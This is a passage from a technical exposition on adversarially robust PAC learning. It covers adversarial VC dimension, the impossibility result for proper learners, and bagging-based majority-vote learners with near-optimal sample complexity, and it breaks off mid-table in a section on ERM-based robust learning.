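In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) replaced each classifier with a corrupted version that has a third output, "always wrong", at every input from which the adversary can reach both labels. Learning against an adversary then becomes ordinary learning of the corrupted classifiers. Their VC dimension, which the paper calls the adversarial VC dimension, equals v.

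Their main example is the class of halfspaces in p dimensions, which label x by the sign of w·x − b. This class has d = p + 1, and they proved that v is also p + 1 when U(x) is a ball of any fixed radius in any of the usual norms. The proof that v is at most p + 1 is short.

With labels −1 and +1, let M_i = y_i(w·x_i − b) be the margin on example i. The adversary can lower each margin by up to ρ, which depends on w and the radius r but not on the example. For a box, ρ = r‖w‖₁. A halfspace is therefore robustly correct on example i exactly when M_i > ρ.

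Take any p + 2 labelled examples. Their margins are linear functions of only p + 1 numbers, the entries of w and b, so they satisfy a relation Σ c_i M_i = 0 whose coefficients depend on the examples alone and are not all zero. Changing all the signs if necessary, we may assume that the coefficients add up to at least zero. Suppose some halfspace is robustly correct wherever c_i is positive and makes a robust error wherever c_i is negative. Then c_i M_i > c_i ρ for each positive coefficient and c_i M_i ≥ c_i ρ for each negative one, so

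Σ c_i M_i > ρ Σ c_i ≥ 0.

This contradicts the relation, so no halfspace produces this pattern of errors. Halfspaces therefore cannot shatter p + 2 examples. They can shatter p + 1, because spreading the points far enough apart makes the radius negligible.

The adversary can even make the dimension smaller. If it can set one coordinate to any value, it can make any halfspace with a non-zero weight on that coordinate wrong on every example, and v drops to p. Montasser and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which H contains every classifier on an infinite set of inputs and the adversary can replace any input with any other. Then d is infinite, but only the two constant classifiers can be robustly correct. In the realizable setting, one example is enough to determine which of the two to return.

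### At most k perturbations per input

No assumption about the shape of the classifiers is necessary if U(x) never contains more than k inputs. Between them, m labelled examples then have at most mk perturbations. Sauer's lemma, a standard result on VC dimension, implies that H can label these in at most (emk/d)^d ways once m is at least d. The labels of the perturbations determine which examples are robust errors, so there are no more patterns of robust errors than there are labellings. To shatter the m examples, H needs 2^m patterns. Solving 2^m ≤ (emk/d)^d for m gives

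v ≤ 2d log₂(3k).

Attias (2024) states this result as v = O(d log k) in *Advances in Robust Statistical Learning Theory*. RERM therefore needs O((d log k + log(1/δ))/ε²) examples in the agnostic setting.

An earlier bound by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, was much larger, with dk log k in place of d log k. They used a stricter loss, the share of a mixture of classifiers that is wrong at the worst perturbation. Suppose an input has three perturbations and each of three classifiers mislabels a different one. An equal mixture of the three has a loss of 1/3, although their majority vote is right on every perturbation. They left open whether about d log k/ε² examples are enough under the stricter loss.

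Because the bound on v uses the logarithm of k rather than k itself, it is much smaller for images. For 32 × 32 colour images with whole-number pixel values and r = 8, log₂ k is about 12,557, so the bound is about 25,000 times d. This is finite, so RERM always works for digital images with enough data, but the amount is far beyond any real data set because d is already enormous for a large network. If U(x) is infinite, as it is for a ball of real vectors, the bound gives no guarantee.

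### Rademacher bounds for linear classifiers and networks

Bounds based on VC dimension usually grow with the number of weights. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, instead used a measure that depends on how large the weights are. The Rademacher complexity of a set F of functions on a given sample is

Rad(F) = E over σ [ max over f in F of (1/m) Σ_i σ_i f(x_i, y_i) ],

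where each σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It measures how closely the best-fitting member of F can follow random signs. If F contains the robust losses of all the classifiers, with values from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier satisfies

robust loss ≤ robust training loss + 2 Rad(F) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

This bound can be useful even for classes of infinite VC dimension.

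An adversary who can change each coordinate by up to r lowers every margin of a linear classifier by the same amount, r‖w‖₁. In the Rademacher complexity, this amount multiplies the sum of the m random signs, which is typically about √m. After division by m, the extra complexity is at most r/(2√m) times the largest possible ‖w‖₁. That largest value is W√p if the weights are in dimension p and have Euclidean length at most W, but it is W if the constraint is ‖w‖₁ ≤ W, so the extra complexity then doesn't depend on the dimension.

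Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended this to every combination of norms. Let the adversary move x by at most r in the s-norm, and let the weights have q-norm at most W, where the q-norm of w is (Σ|w_i|^q)^(1/q). The robust complexity exceeds the ordinary one by at most

(rW / (2√m)) · max( p^(1 − 1/s − 1/q), 1 ).

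They also proved that the robust complexity is at least as large as the ordinary one and at least this extra term divided by √2. The dimension factor disappears exactly when 1/s + 1/q ≥ 1. For weights of bounded Euclidean length (q = 2), an adversary limited to a Euclidean ball (s = 2) adds no dimension factor, but one limited to a box (s = ∞) adds a factor of √p. Against a box, only a bound on ‖w‖₁ avoids a dimension factor, which is a reason to penalize the sum of the absolute weights during training.

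The adversary's addition to the complexity grows with √p, but so does the ordinary complexity. For CIFAR-10, take p = 3,072, m = 50,000, W = 1, r = 8/255 and pixel values of typical size 0.5. The ordinary complexity of linear classifiers with bounded Euclidean length is then about 0.12, and the adversary adds at most 0.004, or about 3%. A linear classifier on these images may well have a high robust error, but mostly because the attack reduces its margin on training and test images alike. The factor √p does not explain a 50-point gap between robust training error and robust test error.

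For neural networks, Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the robust complexity that again depends explicitly on the dimension, whereas the best bounds for ordinary learning depend only on the sizes of the weights and inputs. They also proved an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer, using a substitute loss that is never smaller than the true robust loss. This upper bound does not depend explicitly on the dimension if the sum of the absolute values of the first layer's weights is bounded. In their experiments, the gap between robust training error and robust test error grew with the input dimension, and penalizing the sum of absolute weights could narrow it.

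Awasthi and colleagues bounded the robust loss of one-hidden-layer networks directly, without a substitute loss. A bound on a substitute is of little use when the substitute is much larger than the robust loss. The networks that lead the robustness benchmarks have dozens of layers, so none of these upper bounds covers them. A large lower bound on the complexity also does not prove that a trained network will do badly, because it concerns the worst member of the class and training may produce a better one.

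### Classifiers with private errors

All the guarantees above limit v by restricting either the classifiers or the perturbations. Montasser and colleagues showed that a small VC dimension alone is not enough to limit v. In their construction, each classifier mislabels a set of perturbations that it shares with no other classifier.

Two base points are enough to show the idea. Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to 1,024, with r = 16 and base points 100 and 200, both with the correct label 1. Their perturbation sets, 84 to 116 and 184 to 216, do not overlap. For each two-bit string, H contains one classifier that makes a robust error at exactly those base points whose bit is 1.

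| Bit string | Inputs labelled 0 | Robust error at 100 | Robust error at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | none | no | no |
| 10 | 101 | yes | no |
| 01 | 201 | no | yes |
| 11 | 102 and 202 | yes | yes |

The last two columns contain all four patterns, so the robust loss class shatters the two base points and v is at least 2. But the VC dimension of H is 1. To shatter two inputs, H would need a classifier that labels both of them 0, and 102 and 202 are the only pair for which it has one. Every classifier in H gives those two inputs the same label, so H cannot shatter them.

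The same construction works for n base points and all 2^n bit strings. At each base point where its string has a 1, a classifier labels one private perturbation 0. It labels everything else 1. If a classifier labels two inputs 0, both are private to it, and every other classifier labels both 1. The VC dimension therefore stays at 1, while the robust loss class shatters all n base points. Increasing n makes v arbitrarily large.

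Each perturbation set must be large enough to hold the private errors. With n base points, half of the 2^n strings have a 1 at any given point, so each U(x) needs 2^(n−1) inputs besides x itself. If the inputs are integers, a radius of 16 provides 32 other inputs, which is enough for six base points. A ball of real vectors contains infinitely many inputs, so it is large enough for any n. The construction therefore requires unusual classifiers but can use an ordinary perturbation map.

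Every classifier in this class has zero ordinary error on the base points, so ordinary training and test examples cannot distinguish them.

### Why every proper learner fails

A large v does not by itself prevent learning. In the class above, a learner could always return the classifier for the string of zeros, which makes no errors. Montasser and colleagues therefore removed the classifiers that are robust in too many places.

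The smallest case has three base points, 100, 200 and 300, and three classifiers. Each classifier gives label 0 to just one point, 101, 201 or 301, and fails robustly at one base point. The data come from two of the three base points with equal probability, so the classifier that fails at the remaining point has zero robust error and the problem is realizable. Suppose the learner receives one training example, the point 100. It should not return the classifier that fails there, but it cannot tell from the sample whether the other data point is 200 or 300. A wrong guess gives a robust error of 1/2, and guesses are wrong half the time, so the average robust error is 1/4.

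For a sample of m examples, the construction uses 3m base points and includes only the classifiers that fail at exactly m of them. The proof has four steps.

1. Choose 2m of the base points at random, and let the distribution D be uniform over them, with every label equal to 1. The classifier that fails at exactly the other m points has zero robust error.
2. The learner sees at most m different base points. Given what it has seen, each unseen base point belongs to D with probability at least 1/2, and each point it has seen certainly belongs to D.
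3. A proper learner must return a classifier that fails at m base points. On average, at least m/2 of these belong to D. Since D spreads its probability evenly over 2m points, the expected robust error is at least (m/2)/(2m) = 1/4.
4. This is an average over all the choices of D, so for at least one choice the expected robust error is at least 1/4. If the error exceeded 1/8 with probability less than 1/7, its expectation would be below 1/7 + (6/7)(1/8) = 1/4, which is a contradiction.

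Hence for every m there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 such that every proper learner with m examples has, on some realizable distribution, robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The argument does not depend on how the learner chooses its classifier or on how much computation it uses. (The constant 1/7 is not the best possible. The robust error here can never exceed 1/2, and using this in the fourth step raises the probability to 1/3.)

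Each of these classes is still learnable from a larger sample, because a sample containing all 2m points of D determines exactly where the classifier must be robust. To rule this out, Montasser and colleagues combined the classes for all values of m into one. They gave each m its own set of 3m base points, with no overlap between any of the perturbation sets, and made the classifiers built for one value of m label the base points of every other value 0. Those labels are wrong, so classifiers built for other values of m don't help the learner. They checked every kind of pair of inputs and found that the combined class still has VC dimension 1.

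For the joined class, no sample size fixed in advance lets a proper learner succeed on every distribution. For every m, a proper learner given m examples fails on some distribution over the base points for m. The sample complexity m(ε, δ) is therefore infinite for every proper learner when ε ≤ 1/8 and δ < 1/7. More data do help on any single one of these distributions, because it has finitely many points and with enough examples RERM sees them all.

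This is easy for an improper learner. The classifier that labels every perturbation 1 lies outside the class for a given m, but it has zero robust error. A majority vote of any three members equals this classifier, because no two members make a mistake on the same perturbation.

### What this means for adversarial training

The construction reproduces the main problem seen on CIFAR-10. RERM reaches zero robust training error and the classifier is correct on every unperturbed test input, but its robust error on new examples is high. The VC dimension of the network alone therefore cannot justify adversarial training, and a guarantee for RERM needs some further property of the network, the data or the perturbations.

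The proof does not show that this mechanism causes the gap on CIFAR-10. It uses a worst-case class and then a worst-case distribution for each learner, whereas nobody designs networks so that each has its own errors near particular photographs. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues left open whether natural classes of networks, such as a fixed architecture with bounded weights, have the same separation between proper and improper learning.

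Robust overfitting, the rise in robust test error late in training, also fits the theorem poorly. Early stopping lowers this error by returning earlier weights for the same architecture, so the resulting classifier is still in H. The error it removes therefore comes from which member of H training selects, and a proper method can correct that. The theorem concerns cases where no proper method succeeds reliably.

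Whole-number pixel values allow only finitely many perturbations, so v is finite and proper learning is possible in principle, but this is a weaker defence than it may appear. The construction for m examples needs roughly 6.75^m private perturbations around each base point. A CIFAR-sized image with r = 8 has enough only for m up to about 4,600, well below the 50,000 training images. But a class of VC dimension 11 can contain eleven independent copies of the construction, enough to cover 50,000 examples, and large networks have a VC dimension far greater than 11. By the same count, a proper learner sometimes needs a sample that grows with log k even when d = 1, a factor that improper learners can avoid.

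Yin and colleagues point out that traditional measures such as VC dimension and Rademacher complexity often give vacuous bounds for deep networks even without an adversary, although these networks generalize well in practice. The lack of a useful uniform convergence bound therefore cannot explain why a network's robust error generalizes so much worse than its ordinary error.

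## Majority votes of robust classifiers and the optimal sample size

Every proper learner can fail on a class even when no two of its classifiers make a robust error on the same example, yet a majority vote of any three of them makes no robust errors. In 2019 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that majority votes can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension d, but their bound on the sample size can grow exponentially with d. Two preprints from August and September 2026 replaced this bound with the sample size of ordinary learning, using much simpler learners.

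### Why a vote can be more robust than its members

Take the base point 100, with correct label 1 and perturbations from 84 to 116. Suppose nine classifiers each give label 0 to only one perturbation: the first to 101, the second to 102, and so on up to 109. Each classifier makes a robust error at 100, because an adversary can move the input to the perturbation it misclassifies. To defeat their majority vote, the adversary needs a perturbation that at least five of them misclassify, but at most one classifier misclassifies any given perturbation.

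The adversary can therefore fool every classifier somewhere in U(x), but it can fool only 1/9 of them at any single point. A majority vote depends on the second fraction, because it makes a robust error only if at least half the voters are wrong at the same perturbation.

Voting does not help when the classifiers all make the same mistakes. If all nine classifiers mislabelled 101, both shares would be 1. The learner therefore needs classifiers that make mistakes on different inputs, and it must produce them all from one training sample.

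### The first general learner: boosting and compression

The learner of Montasser and colleagues obtains varied classifiers by boosting, which trains each new classifier to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. In the realizable setting, the learner works as follows.

1. Run RERM on every subset of n training examples, where n is a constant multiple of d. The results form a pool of classifiers.
2. Inflate the sample by replacing each training example with all of its perturbations, each carrying the original label.
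3. Make the inflated set finite. If every classifier in the pool is either right on both of two perturbations or wrong on both, keep only one of the two. By Sauer's lemma, applied with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped, at most about (e²m/d)^(d·d*) perturbations remain.
4. Give the remaining perturbations equal weights. In each round, pick a classifier from the pool whose weighted error is below 1/3, then increase the weights of the perturbations it gets wrong. After a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the size of the set, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right on every perturbation.
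5. Keep only a constant multiple of d* of the chosen classifiers. A suitable selection changes the share of correct votes at every input by less than 1/18, so a majority is still right everywhere.

The fourth step works only if a suitable classifier is always available. If n perturbations are drawn at random according to the current weights, then by ordinary learning theory, with positive probability, every member of H that is right on all n has weighted error below 1/3. These n perturbations come from at most n training examples. When RERM trains on those examples, it returns a classifier from the pool that is right on all their perturbations, including the n drawn ones.

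The final vote has zero robust training error, but it lies outside H, so the VC dimension of H does not directly limit its error on new examples. A compression argument does. Each voter comes from n training examples, so a list of k = O(d·d*) examples determines the whole vote. There are at most m^k such lists. For a fixed list, the other m − k examples act as a fresh test set, and a classifier with robust error above ε passes that test with probability at most e^(−ε(m−k)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error is therefore at most

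(k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

Solving for the sample size gives

m = O( (d·d*/ε) log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε ).

The bound includes the factor d* because every voter's training examples count toward it. For halfspaces, d* is about d, so the bound grows roughly as d². At the other extreme, a class with d = 10 can have d* = 2,047, which makes d·d* equal to 20,470.

This was the best general bound on sample size for seven years. A better one has since replaced it, but the result that finite VC dimension is enough for improper robust learning still holds.

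### Bagging robust classifiers

Breiman introduced bagging in 1996 to stabilize predictions, and Larsen proved in 2023 that it learns with the optimal number of examples when there is no adversary. In August 2026 Montasser showed that bagging also works against an adversary if RERM trains the voters. The algorithm takes m training examples in random order and repeats three steps for each voter.

1. Choose a length t at random from m/4 to m − 1, and keep only the first t examples.
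2. Draw t examples from these with replacement. The result is a bootstrap sample, in which some examples appear several times and others not at all.
3. Run RERM on the bootstrap sample.

The output is the majority vote of all the resulting classifiers. If some member of H has zero robust error, then with probability at least 1 − δ the vote has robust error

O( (d + log(1/δ)) / m ).

The dual dimension no longer affects the sample size, only the number of voters, which is of order d* + log(1/δ). The voters do not depend on one another, so a learner can train them in parallel, whereas boosting has to train its voters in sequence.

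### Averaging before taking the worst perturbation

Let ĥ_S be the classifier that RERM returns on a random sample S of m examples. The robust error of a single run, averaged over samples, is

E over (x, y) [ Pr over S ( ĥ_S(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ) ].

For the classes that defeat proper learners, this stays at 1/4 or more on some distribution. Montasser considers instead

E over (x, y) [ max over z in U(x) of Pr over S ( ĥ_S(z) ≠ y ) ].

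In the first expression, the adversary chooses a perturbation after seeing the classifier. In the second, the adversary must fix one perturbation for each example before the learner draws its sample. For every perturbation map, the second expression shrinks as m grows.

To see why, choose any rule φ that assigns to each input x one perturbation φ(x) in U(x), without looking at the sample. Letting each classifier label φ(x) in place of x gives an ordinary learning problem. Its classifiers have VC dimension at most d, because if they shatter a set of inputs x, then H shatters the corresponding points φ(x), and there are equally many of these. RERM makes no mistakes on the training examples in this problem, because it is right on all their perturbations. Standard generalization bounds then limit how often it errs at φ(x) on a new example.

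The limit is the same for every φ, so it also holds for the most harmful one, which sends each x to the perturbation that the largest share of the classifiers ĥ_S mislabel. This φ depends on the distribution and on RERM, but not on any particular sample. The argument gives no guarantee for a single run of RERM, because the worst perturbation for a single classifier depends on the sample it was trained on.

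The quantity a(x, y) is the share of the classifiers ĥ_S that are wrong at the most harmful perturbation of (x, y). Montasser uses a recent bound from ordinary learning theory to show that the average of a² is at most c·d/m for a constant c. The probability that at least half the classifiers are wrong at the same perturbation is therefore at most 4c·d/m.

The result also implies that a single run of RERM can have high robust error on average only if its output varies from sample to sample, and a majority vote can use that variation. If RERM returned the same classifier on every sample, the two expressions would be equal and that classifier would be robust.

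The classifiers ĥ_S are trained on fresh samples, but a learner has only one sample. Montasser's proof therefore treats the training sample itself as the distribution. A bootstrap sample of n − 1 draws from n examples misses any given example with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. Voters trained on the example classify it correctly. So if at least half of the voters trained without the example are wrong at one of its perturbations, at least 1/(2e), or about 18%, of all the voters are wrong there. The bound on a² makes such examples rare.

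### Binomial bagging: a complete proof

The September preprint by Hanneke and Shaeiri reaches the same bound with a different resampling method and a more elementary proof. Their binomial bagging keeps each training example independently with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on the examples it keeps. The exact form runs RERM on all 2^m subsets of the sample. Let h_A be the classifier that RERM returns for a subset A. The score b(x) is the share of the 2^m classifiers h_A that label x as 1, and the vote labels x as 1 if b(x) is at least 1/2.

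The main lemma bounds the number of leave-one-out mistakes on m examples, provided some member of H makes no robust error on them. For each example i, binomial bagging is run on the other m − 1 examples, and a mistake is counted if the resulting vote makes a robust error on example i. The bound on the number q of mistakes is 60d, however large m is.

We call these q examples "hard". For each hard example i, the vote trained without example i mislabels some perturbation in U(x_i). We fix one such perturbation z_i and call it the witness for i. The rest of the proof uses only these q points, so the size and shape of U(x) no longer matter.

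**Many subsets produce classifiers that make many mistakes.** For each of the q hard examples i, exactly 2^(m−1) subsets omit i, and the classifiers trained on those subsets are the voters in the majority vote trained without i. That vote is wrong at the witness z_i, so at least half of its voters are wrong there. These voters come from at least a quarter of all 2^m subsets. A classifier trained on a subset chosen at random is therefore wrong at an average of at least q/4 witnesses.

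Let p be the fraction of subsets whose classifiers are wrong at q/5 witnesses or more. No classifier is wrong at more than q witnesses, so the average is at most pq + (1 − p)q/5. Comparing this with q/4 gives

1/4 ≤ 1/5 + 4p/5, and hence p ≥ 1/16.

**No pattern with many mistakes can come from many subsets.** Record for each classifier h_A the pattern of witnesses at which it is wrong. Let M be the number of patterns that members of H can produce. By Sauer's lemma,

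M ≤ C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, d),

where C(q, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the q witnesses. At least 2^m/16 subsets produce patterns with q/5 or more mistakes. They share at most M patterns, so one of these patterns comes from at least 2^m/(16M) subsets.

If a subset contains example i, then RERM is right on every perturbation of that example, including z_i. Every subset that produces the chosen pattern must therefore omit each example whose witness the pattern marks as wrong. There are at least q/5 such examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets omit them all. Putting the two counts together,

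2^m/(16M) ≤ 2^(m − q/5), or 2^(q/5) ≤ 16M.

The left side grows exponentially with q, but M grows only as a polynomial of degree d, so q cannot be large.

Suppose a class of VC dimension d = 1 had 60 hard examples. Then at least 1/16 of all subsets would give classifiers that are wrong at 12 or more of the 60 witnesses. The class can produce at most 1 + 60 = 61 patterns on 60 points, so some pattern with at least 12 mistakes would come from at least 1 in 16 × 61 = 976 subsets. But those subsets would all omit the same 12 examples, and only 1 subset in 2^12 = 4,096 does that, so there cannot be 60 hard examples. For q hard examples, the same argument requires 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(1 + q), which fails from q = 49 onwards, so a class with d = 1 has at most 48.

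For general d ≥ 1, Sauer's lemma gives M ≤ (eq/d)^d when q ≥ d. Writing x = q/d and taking d-th roots turns the inequality into 2^(x/5) ≤ 16^(1/d)·ex, and the right side is at most 16ex. At x = 60, the left side is 4,096 and 16ex is about 2,610. The left side grows faster beyond that point, so the inequality fails for all x ≥ 60, and q must be below 60d. If d = 0, the class has only one classifier, which makes no mistakes.

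Hanneke and Shaeiri also give an information-theoretic version of the argument. If the classifier makes a mistake at z_i, the random subset must have omitted example i. A classifier from a class of small VC dimension has few possible error patterns, so its mistakes carry little information about the subset, and there must be few hard examples.

### From leave-one-out mistakes to a guarantee

The lemma bounds the expected robust error. If we draw m + 1 examples from D, train on m of them and test on the last, each example is equally likely to be the one left out, because they all come from the same distribution. The expected robust error is therefore at most 60d/(m + 1). With d = 1, about 6,000 examples are enough to bring it down to 1%.

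Using Markov's inequality to get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ would divide the bound by δ, so a 5% chance of failure would require 20 times as many examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri and Montasser both avoid this with a technique from Aden-Ali and colleagues, which trains on many initial segments of the sample. Let f_t be the binomial-bagging vote trained on the first t examples, for t from m/4 to m − 1. Each f_t is then tested on example t + 1, which is not in its training set.

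When the tests are taken in order, each result is an unbiased estimate of the robust error of f_t, so a concentration inequality keeps the sum of the true robust errors close to the sum of the test results. To bound the test results, we take the tests in reverse order and suppose that we know the first t + 1 examples but not their order. Any of them could have come last, so the lemma limits the chance of a mistake on the last example to 60d/(t + 1). These chances sum to at most 60d·ln 4, or about 83d, over all the segments, and a second concentration inequality keeps the observed number of mistakes near this limit. The average robust error of the classifiers f_t is therefore O((d + log(1/δ))/m).

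Finally, the learner returns the majority vote of the f_t. Whenever this vote makes a robust error on an example, at least half of the f_t are wrong on the same perturbation of that example, so the vote's robust error is at most twice the average robust error of the f_t.

Training on all 2^m subsets is impossible in practice, but a random selection of them is enough, and the number needed again depends on d*. Sampling can change the result of a close vote, so the proof needs a stronger lemma, which also counts an example as hard if a quarter of the voters are wrong at one of its perturbations. The same counting argument proves this lemma with a larger constant.

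### The agnostic setting

On real data, H seldom contains a classifier with zero robust error, and the majority vote then adds too much error. Suppose that 6% of examples have label 0 and a perturbation to which 51% of the voters give label 1, and that every voter is right on everything else. At the worst perturbation, an average of 3.06% of the votes are wrong, but the majority vote has a robust error of 6%. This factor of about two does not matter when the best robust error is zero, but otherwise it can double the error, however many examples the learner has.

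Raising the threshold from 50% to 52% corrects every mistake in this example. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore let the learner choose the threshold from data. The learner splits the sample into thirds, averages the binomial-bagging scores for initial segments that end within the second third, and picks the threshold with the fewest robust errors on the last third.

A good threshold always exists. Suppose an example has label 1, and 70% of the votes at its worst perturbation are for 1. A threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 misclassifies this perturbation with probability 30%, the share of wrong votes. The same holds for label 0. The expected robust error of a random threshold is therefore the average share of wrong votes at each example's worst perturbation, and some threshold does at least as well as this. Finding such a threshold is a one-dimensional problem, so the number of examples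 needed in the held-out third doesn't grow with d.

The share of wrong votes must be close to the best robust error in H. Let s be the smallest number of robust errors that any member of H makes on the sample. When RERM is trained on a random half of the examples, it makes at most s/2 robust errors on that half on average, because the best classifier for the whole sample makes s/2 errors there on average. RERM may make more errors on the omitted half. The difference between the two counts measures how closely a member of H can follow a random division of the sample, which is what Rademacher complexity measures, and it is at most of order √(dm). The leave-one-out shares of wrong votes therefore add up to at most s + O(√(dm)).

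A refinement discounts a small part of each example's loss and removes most of the √(dm) term when the best robust error is low. With R* for the smallest robust error in H, the final guarantee is

R_U(ĥ) ≤ R* + C·( √( R*(d + log(1/δ))/m ) + (d + log(1/δ))/m ).

If (d + log(1/δ))/m is 0.0001 and we ignore the constant C, the excess error is about 0.7% when R* is 50%, but under 0.2% when R* is 3.1%, as in the threshold example with equally likely inputs. When R* is zero, the bound becomes the bound for the realizable case. The learner does not need to know d or R*.

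Montasser treats the agnostic setting with a reduction from 2019. One run of RERM finds the largest part of the sample on which some member of H makes no robust error. Boosting then combines several bagged votes, each of only moderate accuracy, into a classifier for that part, and a compression argument controls its error on new data. The resulting excess error is

O( √( (d·log² m + log(1/δ))/m ) ).

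This is larger than Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound by up to a factor of log m. At m = 50,000 the natural logarithm is about 11, which corresponds to more than 100 times as many examples for the same guarantee if the constants are equal. The table omits constants and the terms in δ.

| Learner | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, boosting and compression | (d·d*/ε) log(d·d*/ε) | d·d*/ε², times logarithmic factors |
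| Montasser, bagging | d/ε | (d/ε²) log²(d/ε) |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, binomial bagging | d/ε | d/ε² |
| Lower bound from ordinary learning | d/ε | d/ε² |

### What "no additional statistical cost" means

Hanneke and Shaeiri summarize their result by saying that robustness "incurs no additional distribution-free statistical cost". This means that for any class of VC dimension d, the number of examples robust learning needs on the hardest distribution and perturbation map is within a constant factor of the number ordinary learning needs on its hardest distribution.

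Robust learning can still need many more examples than ordinary learning on some distributions, as Schmidt and colleagues proved for certain Gaussian data. It can also need far fewer for some perturbation maps. The theorem does not lower the best achievable robust error, such as the 3.1% in the threshold example.

The constants in these bounds are large. For thresholds on a line with a realizable distribution, the direct argument needs 369 examples to guarantee a robust error of 1% with 95% confidence. The leave-one-out lemma needs about 6,000 to guarantee the same error on average, and a confidence guarantee would require more. These constants come from the proofs, and the algorithms may need far fewer examples.

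For a large neural network, the bound 60d/m exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it drops below 1 only if d is at most 833, and the VC dimension of a modern network is far larger. The theorems therefore do not predict that a vote would close the gap between robust training error and robust test error on CIFAR-10. They do show that a very large number of possible perturbations is not in itself an obstacle to robust learning. When U(x) contains at most k inputs, the error bound for a single run of RERM grows with log₂ k, which is about 12,600 for CIFAR-sized images at the usual radius, while the bound for a vote does not depend on k.

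The guarantee is also for improper learners, and no theorem could extend it to proper ones in general. Hanneke and Shaeiri do identify classes for which a proper learner succeeds. Their condition uses the projection number, the smallest whole number k ≥ 2 with the following property: for any collection of members of H, a single member agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a 1/k share of them dissent. Thresholds have projection number 2, because a majority of thresholds is itself a threshold. Intervals have projection number 3. If more than two thirds of a collection of intervals contain the point a, and more than two thirds contain b, then more than one third contain both and therefore every point between them. No point between a and b can then have a two-thirds majority against it, so one interval can match all the clear majorities. A class with finite projection number k has a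 proper robust learner for every perturbation map, with sample size

O( (k·d·log k + log(1/δ)) / ε )

in the realizable setting. The class that defeats all proper learners must therefore have an infinite projection number.

Both 2026 algorithms assume that RERM finds an exact minimum. In the realizable proofs, each voter must correctly classify every perturbation of every example it trained on. Adversarial training cannot certify this even for one image. If voters sometimes fail on their own training examples, a mistake at a witness no longer implies that the subset omitted the example, and the second counting step fails.

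Both papers are preprints, and no correction to either was known by early October 2026. Hanneke and Shaeiri state that they established their results before Montasser's preprint appeared. The two proofs of the realizable bound use different resampling schemes and arguments, which makes an error in the shared conclusion less likely. Both papers disclose extensive use of AI systems. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas emerged from an iterative process with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5, and Montasser used ChatGPT Pro and Codex in developing several ideas and proofs. The leave-one-out lemma is short enough to check by hand, but the high-probability and agnostic results rest on longer arguments and on lemmas from other recent papers.

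### Ensembles of neural networks

Researchers tried voting as a defence for neural networks long before these theorems. *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017) included bagging among its methods. Each network trained on its own bootstrap sample, which contained 63.2% of the training data on average, and the networks voted on the label. The networks behaved quite differently on the same perturbed inputs, and no attack in the experiments fooled most of them at small radii. This is weak evidence of robustness because, as the paper acknowledges, one of the gradients used in its attacks is not the correct gradient for an ensemble.

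Later experiments combined adversarially trained networks. In *Strength in Numbers* (2018), an ensemble kept about 49% accuracy under the strongest attack the researchers could construct, while its most robust member reached only 43.9% and many others did considerably worse. The ensemble combined the networks' outputs instead of counting votes. The paper suggests that each network was more confident on the images where it was robust, so its correct predictions carried more weight than its mistakes.

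*Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) tested a true majority vote. It combined three networks, one trained with PGD, one with TRADES and one with MART (another variant of adversarial training), and reported a robust accuracy of 57.32%. According to the paper, earlier attempts to blend the outputs of such separately trained networks had failed to improve robustness. The vote helped when the networks' losses responded differently enough to perturbations.

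Measuring the robustness of a vote is difficult. A small change to the input usually leaves the vote count unchanged, so a gradient attack on the vote has no direction to follow. The attacker has to find one perturbation that makes two of the three networks misclassify the input, and an attack that concentrates on one network may miss it. The 2020 paper developed several new attacks to address this. The robustness figure it reports still depends on how good those attacks were, and it is not directly comparable with the AutoAttack results for single networks.

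The three networks in that experiment differed in their training objectives, whereas bagging uses one objective and varies the training data. The experiment therefore supports voting in general but does not test the 2026 algorithms. Neither preprint reports experiments. Hanneke and Shaeiri say it is an open question whether bagging adversarially trained networks would improve robust generalization or reduce robust overfitting.

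There are reasons to doubt a large gain. On CIFAR-10, a binomial subsample contains about 25,000 of the 50,000 images, and a bootstrap sample from Montasser's algorithm contains about 20,000 different images on average. Training on so much less data would put each voter at a disadvantage that the vote would have to overcome. Networks may also share more of their mistakes than the classifiers in the theory do, particularly on images where an allowed perturbation changes what a person sees. A useful experiment would attack the vote as a whole and compare it with a single network trained on all the data with the same total computation.

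## Robust learning with an ordinary learner and the number of training calls

Bagging builds a robust learner out of RERM, which is hard to carry out. Methods for ordinary learning are far more common, and they can replace RERM if a robust learner calls them repeatedly on suitably weighted perturbations. The number of calls matters because each call trains a classifier from scratch. This number has to grow with the logarithm of the number of perturbations per example when the learner is ordinary, whereas with RERM it can depend on the dual VC dimension d*.

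### Why one call on all the perturbations is not enough

Suppose each U(x) contains at most k inputs and the learner can list them. The learner could add every perturbation to the training set, with the label of the original example, and run ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) on this inflated set. If some member of H makes no robust errors on the sample, ERM must return a classifier that labels the whole inflated set correctly, so a single call is enough to implement RERM.

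In the agnostic setting this can fail badly, because ERM minimizes the number of misclassified perturbations, while the robust error counts examples with at least one misclassified perturbation. *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2023) shows the difference with thresholds on a line. A smaller version of that example has eight training examples with four perturbations each.

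| Number of examples | Label | Perturbations of each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 500 and three inputs above 600 |
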